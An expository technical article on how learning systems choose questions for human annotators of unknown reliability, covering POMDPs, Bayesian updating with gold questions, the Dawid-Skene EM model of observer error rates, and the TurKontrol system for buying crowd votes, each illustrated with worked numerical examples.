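# Planning Queries to Human Teachers of Unknown Competence

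## The problem of asking people whose reliability is hidden

Many learning systems get their information by asking people. A company that trains a language model pays annotators to choose the better of two replies, and a researcher who builds an image classifier pays strangers on the internet to label photographs. The answers cost money, and some of them are wrong. The system does not know the right answers and usually does not know how reliable each person is, so it cannot tell a good answer from a bad one by looking at it. It has to use the same replies to work out both what is true and whom to trust, while deciding whom to ask next and when to stop paying. Statisticians studied a version of this problem in the 1970s using doctors' assessments of patients. Researchers in crowdsourcing (giving small tasks to a large, mostly anonymous workforce), robotics and language-model training have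 since faced it too.

*Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (Karger, Oh and Shah, 2011) describes a taskmaster who wants to know whether an image is suitable for children and pays workers on an online marketplace a few cents to judge it. Some workers are careful, while others answer arbitrarily to collect the fee. Suppose the system has one such image, several people it could pay, and no record of any of them. Call the possible answers A (suitable) and B (not suitable). One person replies "A". How much should the system trust the reply, and has it learned anything about the person who gave it?

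The *learner* is the system that asks questions, and a *teacher* is anyone who answers them. A *query* is one question put to one teacher, usually at a cost. A teacher's *competence* is how likely they are to answer correctly.

### Decisions about a state the learner cannot see

The usual mathematical description of such a situation is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It models an agent that makes decisions in sequence without seeing the true state of the world, which it must infer from observations. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, set out the standard definition, using the example of a robot in an office building that may not know which floor it is on. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the present action, so that the earlier history adds nothing.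 The definition has six pieces and a discount factor. For the image they look like this (the sums of money are only illustrative):

| Piece | General meaning | The image question |
|---|---|---|
| States, $S$ | Every way the world could be | Which answer is true, together with the competence of each teacher |
| Actions, $A$ | What the learner can do | Put the question to teacher 1, teacher 2 and so on, or stop and announce A or B |
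| Transition function, $T$ | The probability of each next state, given the present state and the action | Asking changes nothing: the true answer and the teachers stay as they were |
| Observations, $\Omega$ | What the learner can see | The reply "A" or the reply "B" |
| Observation function, $O$ | The probability of each observation, given the action and the resulting state | How often a teacher of that competence gives that reply when that answer is true |
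| Reward function, $R$ | The payoff of each action in each state | A loss of 5 cents per query, a gain of 1 dollar for a correct final judgement, nothing for a wrong one |
| Discount factor, $\gamma$ | A number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards | A correct judgement is worth slightly less after ten queries than after one |

The learner aims to maximise the expected sum of its discounted rewards. This equals the expected sum of undiscounted rewards in a process that has a $1-\gamma$ chance of ending at every step.

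Under this definition, Kaelbling and colleagues treat stopping to ask a question as one more action, which may take time or energy and which changes what the agent knows. The agent weighs it against all its other actions on the same scale. The transition function is unusually simple in the image case, because a query alters neither the image nor the person. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2026) make the same simplification in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, where the hidden state stays fixed and only the learner's information about it changes. With a stream of images, the true answer would change from one image to the next but the teachers would stay the same, so it can be useful to find out how good they are.

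The learner maintains a *belief*, a probability distribution over all the states, and updates it at each step. Remembering only the most probable state would not be enough. A learner that is 51 percent sure of A and one that is 99 percent sure have the same best guess, but the less certain one may do well to ask again. Kaelbling and colleagues note that if the learner computes its belief properly, further detail about past actions and observations would give it no more information about the current state.

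Bayes' rule updates the belief after each reply. Write $t$ for the true answer, $c = (c_1, \dots, c_n)$ for the competences of the $n$ teachers, $b(t,c)$ for the belief before the query, and $o$ for the reply of teacher $j$. Because the state stays put, the general POMDP update reduces to

$$b'(t,c) = \frac{P(o \mid t, c_j)\; b(t,c)}{\sum_{t',c'} P(o \mid t', c'_j)\; b(t',c')}$$

In words, the learner takes each combination of truth and competences, multiplies its old probability by the chance that teacher $j$ would have given this reply under that combination, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. The learner has to keep a joint belief rather than separate probabilities for the truth and each teacher's competence, because the replies make these dependent on one another, as the example below shows. With two possible answers and two levels of competence, the number of states grows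 from eight for two teachers to 2,048 for ten. Even with two states, the number of possible beliefs is infinite because a probability can be any number from 0 to 1, as Dai, Lin and colleagues (2013) point out in *POMDP-based control of workflows for crowdsourcing*. This is one reason why exact solutions of POMDPs take so much computation.

### What one answer teaches, and what two teach

Karger and colleagues use a deliberately crude model of workers, the spammer-hammer model, in which a "hammer" always answers correctly and a "spammer" guesses at random. A slightly less extreme version is enough to show how a learner updates its beliefs. At the start, the correct answer is equally likely to be A or B. Each teacher is equally likely to be an expert, who answers correctly 90 percent of the time, or a guesser, who is right half the time. The learner asks one teacher, who replies "A".

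| Truth and teacher | Belief before | Chance of the reply "A" | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, expert | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.45 |
| A, guesser | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| B, expert | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| B, guesser | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

The products sum to 0.5, and dividing each by 0.5 gives the last column. The probability that A is true is now 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70. The probability that the teacher is an expert is 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.50, unchanged. Because the learner had no idea which answer was right, an expert and a guesser were equally likely to say "A", so the answer gives no evidence about which one the teacher is. The learner could ask this teacher about a hundred different images and, with no other source of information about any of them, still learn nothing about whether the teacher is an expert.

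The belief now links the truth about the image to the teacher's competence, though. The teacher is an expert with probability 0.45/0.70, or 0.643, if A is true, but 0.05/0.30, or 0.167, if B is true. Any later evidence about the image will therefore also be evidence about the teacher.

Suppose the learner asks a second teacher, who also says "A". A teacher of unknown type says "A" with probability 0.7 when A is true (half of 0.9 plus half of 0.5) and with probability 0.3 when B is true. So

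$$P(\text{A true} \mid \text{both say A}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.7^2}{0.5 \times 0.7^2 + 0.5 \times 0.3^2} = \frac{0.245}{0.290} = 0.845$$

To update its estimate of the first teacher's competence, the learner adds the probabilities of the two cases in which that teacher is an expert and both teachers say "A". The case where A is true has probability 0.5 × 0.45 × 0.7 = 0.1575, where 0.45 is the chance that the first teacher is an expert and answers correctly. The case where B is true has probability 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.0075. The total is 0.165. Dividing this by 0.290, the probability that both teachers say "A", gives a probability of 0.569 that the first teacher is an expert. The same holds for the second teacher, so their agreement has raised the learner's opinion of both.

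If the second teacher says "B" instead, the two replies cancel and the probability that "A" is true returns to 0.50. The probability that each teacher is an expert falls from 0.50 to 0.405, because at least one of them has made a mistake and the learner does not know which. This pair of replies has probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 whichever answer is true. The probability that the teachers give these replies and the first is an expert is 0.5 × 0.45 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.085, and 0.085/0.21 = 0.405. The calculation for the second teacher is the same by symmetry.

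A learner can test a teacher more directly with a *gold question*, one whose answer the learner already knows and which it asks only to see how the teacher does. The probability that the teacher is an expert becomes 0.45/(0.45 + 0.25) = 0.643 after a right answer and 0.05/(0.05 + 0.25) = 0.167 after a wrong one. The belief after the first reply already included both figures, and the gold question settles which one applies.

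A second opinion and a gold question are really the same test at different strengths. In both cases the learner holds a teacher's reply up against something it already believes, and the stronger that belief is, the more the reply tells about the teacher:

| Belief in A before the query | Probability of an expert after "A" | Probability of an expert after "B" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (no idea) | 0.500 | 0.500 |
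| 0.70 (one earlier reply of "A") | 0.569 | 0.405 |
| 0.90 | 0.621 | 0.265 |
| 1.00 (gold question) | 0.643 | 0.167 |

The learner can infer competence only from agreement between answers or from questions with known answers. In the table, failures move the belief much further than successes. A guesser passes a gold question half the time, so one pass is weak evidence of expertise, but an expert fails only one time in ten, so one failure is much stronger evidence of guessing.

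Agreement is evidence of reliability only under conditions that the example assumes. Teachers must tend towards the truth. Karger and colleagues require the crowd's average accuracy to exceed one half, because teachers who are always wrong also agree perfectly, and their answers alone would not reveal the error. The calculation also treats the teachers' errors as independent given the true answer. Two guessers who copied from each other would always agree, so they would look like experts.

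Gold questions avoid both problems, but they cost as much as any other query and add nothing about the items the learner wants to know about. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) describes the common practice of scattering them among the regular questions so that workers cannot anticipate or detect them. Requesters choose how many to use largely by habit. Bragg, Mausam and Weld report in *Optimal Testing for Crowd Workers* that requesters typically make gold questions a fixed 10 to 30 percent of every worker's questions, a policy they call arbitrary and wasteful. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb from earlier work on tasks such as guessing prices, which is to use about the square root of the number of labels the worker provides, or roughly ten for a worker who gives a hundred. A small pool of gold questions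 also becomes less effective over time, because workers come to recognise the repeated ones and flag them. Using the gold questions as an entrance exam does not solve this, because a worker who passes may stop trying afterwards.

### Comparisons of better and worse

In much recent work the teacher does not say whether something is A or B but which of two things is better. The hidden truth is then a *utility function* $U$, which assigns a value to every item, and the usual model of the teacher is *Boltzmann-rational*. Such a teacher picks the better item with a probability that rises with the gap in value:

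$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \frac{e^{\beta U(i)}}{e^{\beta U(i)} + e^{\beta U(j)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(U(i)-U(j))}}$$

The *rationality parameter* $\beta$ represents the teacher's competence. At $\beta = 0$ the teacher guesses, and at very large values the teacher almost never errs. With $\beta = 1$ and a gap of 2.2, the probability of choosing the better item is 0.90, the same as the expert's accuracy in the example. If the gap is halved, the probability falls to 0.75. The expert-or-guesser model lacks this effect because its expert is equally accurate on every question. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that the Boltzmann model misses much about how people decide, but they value it for capturing one property, that people make more mistakes when the options are close.

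The formula depends only on the product of $\beta$ and the gap, so a teacher who picks the better item three times out of four may be a good judge of a close pair or a poor judge of an easy one. The learner cannot tell which by repeating the comparison with that teacher, no matter how many times. But asking several teachers about the same pair does show how their values of $\beta$ compare, because the gap is the same for all of them.

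The expert-or-guesser idea also applies to comparisons. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) describe an annotator who with some probability is fully committed and otherwise labels at random. As an alternative, they offer the Boltzmann form with a parameter between 0 and 1. In both versions the parameter represents effort, which the annotator chooses and the company paying them cannot observe. They also point out a limit of all such models. Questions about language often have no clearly correct answer, and people's preferences differ, so an answer that goes against the majority may come from a careful person with different taste. The learner can therefore treat disagreement as error only to the extent that the teachers share a utility function.

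### What to ask, whom to ask, when to stop

The learner in the image example had only one question, so it just had to decide which teachers to ask and when to stop. In general, it also has to decide what to ask, and each of these three choices affects the others.

A question that is good for learning values will often be poor for testing teachers, and vice versa. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) show in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that a comparison with a nearly certain outcome contributes little information about the values of the items. A learner trying to learn values should therefore prefer questions whose answers are in real doubt. For testing teachers, Liu and colleagues conclude in their work on golden questions that the answers should be highly certain, because committed and random annotators behave most differently on such questions. They also conclude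 that golden questions should look like the normal ones.

Whom to ask depends on what the learner has already found out about the teachers. In the expert-or-guesser example, a stranger's next answer is right with probability 0.70. That probability is 0.643 × 0.9 + 0.357 × 0.5 = 0.757 for a teacher who has passed one gold question, and 0.567 for one who has failed it. These differences are useful only if the learner can go back to the same person. Karger and colleagues analysed a marketplace where each batch of tasks goes to a worker whom the taskmaster may never see again. They proved that choosing questions based on earlier replies does not improve how the minimum cost grows with the required reliability in such a marketplace. They concluded that a system for tracking workers' reputations is essential to getting the full benefit of adaptive questioning.

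Deciding when to stop is harder than it looks. In the example, with the payoffs from the first table and no discount, a learner whose first teacher says "A" can announce A and be correct with probability 0.70. It could instead pay 5 cents to ask a second stranger. If the second reply is "A", the learner will still announce A. If it is "B", the belief in A falls to 0.50, and A is still as good a guess as B. Neither reply improves the judgement, so the expected accuracy stays at 0.58 × 0.845 + 0.42 × 0.50 = 0.70. A *myopic rule*, which picks the next step by its immediate benefit alone, would therefore stop.

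But the learner could also plan to buy a third reply whenever the first two conflict. The majority of three is correct with probability 0.784, and the extra 0.084 is worth 8.4 cents. The second query costs 5 cents and the third costs 5 cents in 42 percent of cases, for an average of 7.1 cents, so the plan is worthwhile even though the second query alone would waste money. A query's *value of information*, the expected improvement it brings to later decisions, can depend on queries that have not happened yet. This is why the learner uses a POMDP, which evaluates whole plans, and not just Bayes' rule with a threshold.

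This problem also arises in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method for training language models. A developer collects comparisons from many people, fits a reward function to them, and trains the model to score well on it. The fitting step usually treats all the comparisons as if they came from one teacher with a fixed noise level. Suppose that half the annotators follow the Boltzmann formula with $\beta = 1$ and half flip coins. The pool then picks the better item 70 percent of the time when the gap is 2.2 and 62.5 percent of the time when it is 1.1. A learner that assumes a single teacher with $\beta = 1$ would infer gaps of 0.85 and 0.51. Both are too small, and the larger is only 1.66 times the smaller when it should be twice as large. Because the ratio is wrong, no single value of $\beta$ can correct both estimates, and more data from the same pool would only make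 the learner more confident in them.

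## Estimating doctors' error rates without knowing the right answers

A learner can avoid that mistake by estimating a separate error rate for each teacher, even if nobody ever reveals a right answer. Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They considered patient records, where many entries are judgements that a doctor may get wrong and the true entry is unavailable.

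Statisticians still use their example as a test case. Five anaesthetists read a standard form for each of 45 patients and rated the patient's health before an operation on a scale from 1 to 4. According to *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023), the first anaesthetist rated all the forms three times, several weeks apart, and the other four rated them once, giving seven ratings per patient and 315 in all. All seven ratings agree for only 16 of the 45 patients, and the first anaesthetist's own three ratings differ for 13 of the 45.

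### An error table for each doctor

Dawid and Skene describe a teacher's competence with a table of probabilities, usually called a confusion matrix. It has one row for each true category and one column for each possible reply. The entry $\theta_{j,k,l}$ is the probability that teacher $j$ replies $l$ when the truth is $k$. Each row sums to one, and a perfect teacher has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

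A table can represent biases that a single accuracy figure would hide. Pullin and colleagues fitted the same model to five dentists who judged from X-rays whether teeth were healthy or decayed. On 789 teeth, only the fifth dentist saw decay. According to the fitted tables, the first four dentists were very good at recognising healthy teeth and worse at recognising decay, while the fifth was better at recognising decay. The anaesthetists' most common errors were of one point on the scale. Pullin and colleagues also tried a simpler model that spreads each anaesthetist's errors evenly over the wrong categories. Its score for predicting left-out patients was 11.7 log units lower, with a standard error of 3.2. (Their text calls the simpler model slightly preferred, but higher scores are better on this measure, so the figures favour the full table.)

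The model needs one more set of numbers, the prevalences $\pi_k$, which are the shares of patients in each true category. If $y_{ij}$ is teacher $j$'s reply about patient $i$, the probability of all the replies is

$$P(y \mid \theta, \pi) = \prod_{i} \sum_{k} \pi_k \prod_{j} \theta_{j,k,y_{ij}}$$

For each patient, the formula multiplies the prevalence of each category the patient might belong to by the chance of each reply given that category, then adds up the results. If a teacher rates a patient more than once, each rating contributes its own factor.

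The model again multiplies the chances together, which assumes that errors are independent given the truth. This is questionable even for one person. The first anaesthetist rated patient 12 as a 2 on all three occasions, and the model counts this as three pieces of evidence, but the anaesthetist may have remembered the earlier rating or reached it the same way each time. Different teachers can also share errors, a problem covered in a later section. Recent users of the model still assume independence. *ExeCRE* (2026) treats pieces of computer-generated code as the teachers and their outputs as the replies, and assumes that the outputs are independent given the hidden class of the input.

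### Going back and forth between truth and competence

The learner could fill in each error table by counting if it had the true categories, and it could calculate the probable categories with Bayes' rule if it had the tables. It has neither, so Dawid and Skene alternate between the two using the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which Dempster, Laird and Rubin (1977) had named and described in general form two years earlier. Here $q_{ik}$ is the current probability that patient $i$ belongs to category $k$, and $I$ is the number of patients.

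The expectation step, or E-step, holds the tables fixed and updates the beliefs about the patients:

$$q_{ik} = \frac{\pi_k \prod_j \theta_{j,k,y_{ij}}}{\sum_m \pi_m \prod_j \theta_{j,m,y_{ij}}}$$

The maximisation step, or M-step, holds those beliefs fixed and fills in the tables by counting, with each patient counted partly in each category. If every teacher rates every patient once,

$$\pi_k = \frac{1}{I}\sum_i q_{ik}, \qquad \theta_{j,k,l} = \frac{\sum_{i:\,y_{ij}=l} q_{ik}}{\sum_i q_{ik}}$$

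A small invented example shows a full iteration. Three doctors, A, B and C, sort four patients into categories 1 and 2. A and B always agree, and C agrees with them on half the patients. The usual starting estimate of the probability that a patient belongs to a category is the share of doctors who chose that category.

| Patient | A | B | C | Starting belief in category 1 | After one iteration | After two |
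|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.980 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.926 | 0.997 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.074 | 0.003 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.00 | 0.020 | 0.002 |

The starting beliefs for category 1 add up to 2, so its prevalence is 0.5. Doctor A replied "1" for patients 1 and 2, who account for 1.67 of that total. The M-step therefore gives A a probability of 1.67/2 = 0.833 of recognising category 1, and B gets the same. Doctor C replied "1" for patients 1 and 3, who account for 1.33, so C gets 1.33/2 = 0.667. The rows for category 2 come out the same by symmetry.

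The next E-step updates the beliefs about each patient's category. For patient 2, category 1 scores 0.5 × 0.833 × 0.833 × 0.333 = 0.1157, and category 2 scores 0.5 × 0.167 × 0.167 × 0.667 = 0.0093. The belief in category 1 rises from 0.67 to 0.1157/0.1250 = 0.926. With these firmer beliefs, the next M-step raises the estimated accuracy of A and B to 0.953 and lowers C's to 0.527. The estimates converge on A and B always being right and C doing no better than chance.

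No iteration of EM lowers the likelihood, and Dawid and Skene call the method "slow but sure". But the likelihood can have several peaks, and the starting point determines which one EM reaches. If every patient starts at 50:50, EM stays there, because the M-step gives each doctor two identical rows and the E-step then returns the same 50:50 probabilities.

Once the learner has the tables, it can weigh each reply by who gave it. In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, Passonneau and Carpenter work through a case where category 1 has a prevalence of 0.2 and category 2 has a prevalence of 0.8. Two annotators choose category 1 and a third chooses category 2. The first two recognise category 1 with probabilities 0.75 and 0.65, but they also wrongly report it in 40 and 30 percent of category 2 cases. The third is right 90 percent of the time on category 1 and 80 percent on category 2. The model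 gives category 1 a probability of only 0.11, even though most of the annotators chose it. This is partly because category 1 is rare, but the probability would still be only 0.34 if the two categories were equally common. The same calculation gives no weight to an annotator whose table has identical rows, since that person's reply does not depend on the truth. An annotator who is always wrong about a two-way question is as informative as one who is always right, as long as the learner knows which one is replying.

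### What the answers cannot reveal

The learner cannot find that out from the answers alone. In the example with four patients, suppose that patients 1 and 2 belong to category 2, patients 3 and 4 belong to category 1, and doctors A and B are wrong every time. Each row of replies still has probability 0.25, so the likelihood is 1/256, as before. Swapping the category names and inverting every doctor's competence never changes the fit. The anaesthetists' four categories can be named in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways, which all fit equally well and would still do so after more ratings of the same kind.

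The learner therefore needs an assumption from outside the data. Starting EM from the vote shares supplies one informally, because it leads EM to the likelihood peak where most teachers are usually right.

A prior makes the same assumption explicit. Pullin and colleagues' default is roughly equivalent to having seen each teacher answer eight questions in each category and get 60 percent right. This is a weak belief about any one teacher, but its effect accumulates across teachers and categories. With two categories and three teachers who are each 90 percent accurate in both, the prior favours the correct peak over its mirror image by more than a billion to one. Gold questions require no assumption about the crowd. If the learner knows that patient 1 belongs to category 1, the mirror-image solution is impossible, because it implies that A and B would never have replied "1" for that patient.

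Without further assumptions, the model also needs at least three teachers. Two teachers answering a two-way question can produce four patterns of replies, whose frequencies give three independent facts. The model has five unknowns, the prevalence and two accuracies for each teacher, so many solutions fit perfectly even after an anchor has ruled out the mirror images. A third teacher raises both counts to seven. Three teachers are still not enough if their replies have no pattern to exploit. If they all guess, for instance, the replies contain no information about the patients.

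### One best estimate or a whole distribution

EM produces a single best-fitting set of tables, whereas a Bayesian analysis starts from a prior and gives a probability distribution over all possible sets of tables. Pullin and colleagues estimated the chance that the first anaesthetist recognises a category 1 patient at 0.86, with a 90 percent interval from 0.79 to 0.93. They warn that single best estimates are overconfident and that EM often gives probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, which are rarely plausible for a person.

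Their analysis leaves almost no doubt about the category of 40 of the 45 patients. The other five are patients 2, 3, 12, 36 and 38. A plain vote, the maximum-likelihood solution and the Bayesian analysis all agree on every patient except four of these five.

| Patient | First anaesthetist's three ratings | The other four | Most votes | Maximum likelihood | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3, 3, 3 | 4, 3, 3, 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
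| 12 | 2, 2, 2 | 3, 3, 4, 3 | tie of 2 and 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 36 | 4, 3, 3 | 4, 3, 4, 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 38 | 2, 3, 2 | 3, 2, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Patient 2 shows why the results differ. The second anaesthetist gave a rating of 4 to only three patients, including patient 2, and the maximum-likelihood solution puts all three in category 4. It therefore estimates that this anaesthetist has zero probability of rating a category 3 patient "4". That zero rules out category 3 for patient 2, although five of the seven ratings were 3. To fit those ratings, the solution must also estimate, from nine ratings, that the first anaesthetist rates category 4 patients "3" more often than "4". In the Bayesian analysis, the prior keeps every estimated probability above zero, and patient 2 has a 0.98 probability of being in category 3.

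Both methods are confident about patient 2, but they contradict each other. Category 4 has so few patients that the prior largely determines the result, so a posterior is not automatically safer than a point estimate. With a posterior, though, the learner can change the prior and rerun the analysis to see how much the answer depends on it.

A single estimate also omits how uncertain a teacher's accuracy is, which matters to a learner that will ask more questions. Suppose one teacher has passed three gold questions out of four and another has passed 75 out of 100. The best single estimate is 0.75 for both. If all accuracies were equally likely beforehand, the chance that a teacher's true accuracy is above 0.80 is 26 percent for the first and about 10 percent for the second. A learner that already has a teacher with an accuracy of 0.80 therefore has more to gain from testing the first. If it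 treated 0.75 as certain for both, it would have no reason to test either.

The loss can also perpetuate itself. In the example with four patients, EM estimated that doctor C's answers were no better than coin flips. A learner that acted on this estimate would stop asking C, and so would never collect the replies that might correct it.

### Difficulty, several kinds of skill, and the items themselves

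The error table takes no account of the fact that some patients are harder to classify than others. Whitehill and colleagues proposed a model in 2009 that gives each item an easiness $\delta_i$ above zero as well as giving each teacher a skill $\alpha_j$:

$$P(\text{teacher } j \text{ is right about item } i) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_j \delta_i}}$$

This is the same curve as the Boltzmann formula, with easiness in place of the gap in value. As easiness approaches zero, even experts' answers approach random guesses. A negative skill describes a teacher who tends to be wrong, so the mirror-image problem remains. Only the product of skill and easiness matters, as with $\beta$ and the gap in value, so doubling every skill and halving every easiness leaves the model's predictions unchanged.

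*Crowdsourcing Control* (Lin, Mausam and Weld, 2012) reviews another formula, from earlier work by Dai and colleagues, which gives the accuracy as $\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + (1-d)^{\gamma}\right)$ for an item of difficulty $d$ between 0 and 1 and a worker with error-proneness $\gamma$. At a difficulty of 0.5, a worker with $\gamma = 0.2$ is right 94 percent of the time and one with $\gamma = 3$ is right 56 percent. The formula never drops below one half, so it includes the anchor, but it rules out workers who misunderstand the task and get it backwards.

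Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, also account for how sharply an item separates good raters from bad ones and how easily a rater can get it right by guessing. They argue that Dawid and Skene's model misses features of real rating data, and that this biases any model later trained on the labels.

Teachers can also differ in what they are good at. In a model that Welinder and colleagues introduced in 2010, each item is a point $x_i$ in a space of several dimensions. Each teacher has a vector $w_j$ of length one for the features they attend to, a noise level $\sigma_j$ and a threshold $\tau_j$ for saying yes:

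$$P(\text{teacher } j \text{ says yes to item } i) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w_j \cdot x_i - \tau_j}{\sigma_j}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose a patient scores 2 for heart and −1 for lungs, the noise level is 1 and the threshold is 0. A doctor who looks only at the heart declares the patient fit with probability 0.98, and one who looks only at the lungs does so with probability 0.16. They would often disagree, and under a model with one dimension at least one of them would have to count as unreliable. The fifth dentist may differ from the others only in threshold, needing less evidence to report decay.

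A third extension uses the content of the items. If each item comes with measurements $f_i$, such as the pixels of a scan, the learner can train a classifier at the same time as it estimates the error tables. With two categories, a logistic classifier takes the place of the common prevalence:

$$P(t_i = 1 \mid f_i) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-v \cdot f_i}}$$

where $t_i$ is the true category and $v$ is a list of weights to be learned. The E-step combines this prediction with the teachers' replies, and the M-step refits both the error tables and the classifier to the resulting beliefs. In effect, the classifier acts as one more opinion, so the learner can assess a teacher even on items that nobody else has rated. If the classifier has learned the teachers' mistakes, however, its agreement with them proves little.

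*BayesPath* (2026) uses a related idea to check an AI system that identifies tissue on pathology slides. An initial scan provides a starting belief for each slide, and the system's answer for each view of the slide counts as one vote. EM then estimates the system's error table without any true labels. The developers compared this table with the true errors and found that it included the main ones, such as mistaking heart for muscle.

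### When a plain vote does as well

All these models cost more effort than counting votes, and sometimes they gain nothing. With two categories, the log-odds that an item belongs to category 1 are

$$\log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2} + \sum_j \log\frac{\theta_{j,1,y_j}}{\theta_{j,2,y_j}}$$

where $y_j$ is teacher $j$'s reply. If the categories are equally common and every teacher has the same accuracy in both, the first term is zero and every reply moves the total by the same amount, up or down. The sign of the total is then simply the majority vote. For three teachers who are all 70 percent accurate, no model can improve on the 78.4 percent that a majority achieved in the earlier example.

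When teachers differ in accuracy, voting can do worse than following the best one. If one teacher is 90 percent accurate and the other two are 60 percent accurate, voting is right 79.2 percent of the time. A learner that knew these figures would always follow the best teacher and be right 90 percent of the time, because that teacher is more likely to be right even when the other two agree on a different answer. The gain of 10.8 percentage points is the most a model could achieve in this example, since a real learner has to estimate the accuracies. With five anaesthetists and four categories, the model has 63 free numbers to estimate from 315 ratings. As a compromise for such cases, Pullin and colleagues describe a hierarchical model that pulls each teacher's table towards the group's average.

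The choice of method makes little difference on the anaesthetists' data. The maximum-likelihood solution agrees with the plain vote on 42 of the 45 patients, differs from it on two and breaks the one tie. The Bayesian analysis differs from the vote on one patient and breaks the tie the other way. Since nobody knows the true categories, these figures measure only how often the methods differ.

Lin and colleagues tested their system on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, using questions with known answers. On mathematics questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, the system eliminated 83.2 percent of the errors that majority voting made. But the system also decided when to buy another answer, so better aggregation accounts for only part of that gain. In a separate live test on a visual task, their EM algorithm also did better than majority voting.

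The anaesthetists' ratings involved no such decisions; every form received seven ratings, whatever the first few had been. The 16 patients on whom all the ratings agreed accounted for 112 of the 315 ratings, more than a third. Patient 3 also received seven, which split four to three, and ended with a probability of 0.60 for category 2 and 0.40 for category 1. Dawid and Skene's method can identify the patients who needed another opinion and the doctors best placed to give it, but only after the data have been collected.

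## Deciding when to buy another vote on Mechanical Turk

A system has to decide after each reply whether another is worth its price, or it may pay for seven ratings when three would do. *Decision-Theoretic Control of Crowd-Sourced Workflows* (Dai, Mausam and Weld, 2010) presented such a system for Mechanical Turk, called TurKontrol, and tried it on simulated workers. *Artificial Intelligence for Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Dai, Mausam and Weld, 2011) ran it with real workers. The fullest account, by Dai and colleagues (2013), starts with the simplest case, a question with two possible answers that the system can put to one worker after another until it decides to submit an answer.

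### Why one worker's mistake is bad news about the others

TurKontrol uses the accuracy formula from the previous section, $a(d,\gamma) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + (1-d)^{\gamma}\right)$, where $d$ is the question's difficulty and $\gamma$ is the worker's error parameter, which is higher for worse workers. At a difficulty of 0.5, a worker with $\gamma = 1$ is right 75 percent of the time and one with $\gamma = 2$ is right 62.5 percent of the time. Both are nearly perfect on very easy questions and little better than guessing on very hard ones. The formula assumes that workers do their best and do not collude.

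Dai and colleagues point out that the errors of such workers are not independent given the true answer, as they are in Dawid and Skene's model. A mistake is evidence that the question is hard, which makes other workers more likely to get it wrong too. Suppose that a question is equally likely to be easy ($d = 0.1$) or hard ($d = 0.9$), and that every worker has $\gamma = 1$. Workers are then right 95 percent of the time on easy questions and 55 percent of the time on hard ones, or 75 percent overall. If the first worker makes a mistake, the probability that the question is hard rises from 0.50 to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05) = 0.90, and the next worker's chance of being right falls from 0.75 to 0.59.

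This makes agreement between workers weaker evidence that they are right. If two workers give the same answer in this example, they are right with probability 0.855. The probability would be 0.90 under a model that gave every worker a fixed accuracy of 75 percent. TurKontrol therefore treats workers' errors as independent only given both the correct answer and the question's difficulty, and it has to infer the two together.

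### A decision problem with 22 states

In the POMDP for a question with two answers, each state is a pair $(d, v)$, where $d$ is the question's difficulty and $v$ is its true answer. The system has three actions: buy another vote, submit "true" or submit "false". Its observations are the workers' votes, and the accuracy formula gives their probabilities. Each vote has a cost, and a wrong submission brings a penalty. Difficulty can be any number from 0 to 1, but Dai and colleagues round it to eleven values (0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1), so the POMDP has only 2 × 11 = 22 states.

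The next table shows how the belief changes over a few votes. At the start, all 22 states are equally likely, and every worker has $\gamma = 1$.

| Votes so far | Belief in "true" | Expected difficulty | Chance that the next worker is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| True | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| True, true | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.79 |
| True, false | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| True, false, true | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.67 |

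The first vote gives no information about a question's difficulty, just as a teacher's first reply gives none about the teacher's competence. If the second vote conflicts with the first, the question looks harder, and a third vote becomes less useful because its chance of being right drops from 75 to 67 percent.

Whether to buy another vote depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. In this example, each vote costs 1 and there is no discounting. After a single vote of "true", the system could submit that answer and be right with probability 0.75. Buying a second vote, and a third if the first two conflict, raises that probability to 0.806 and takes 1.3 extra votes on average. With a penalty of 10, this plan costs 1.3 but reduces the expected penalty by only 0.56. Longer plans do no better, so the system submits after one vote. With a penalty of 100, the same plan reduces the expected penalty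 by 5.6, so the system should keep buying votes.

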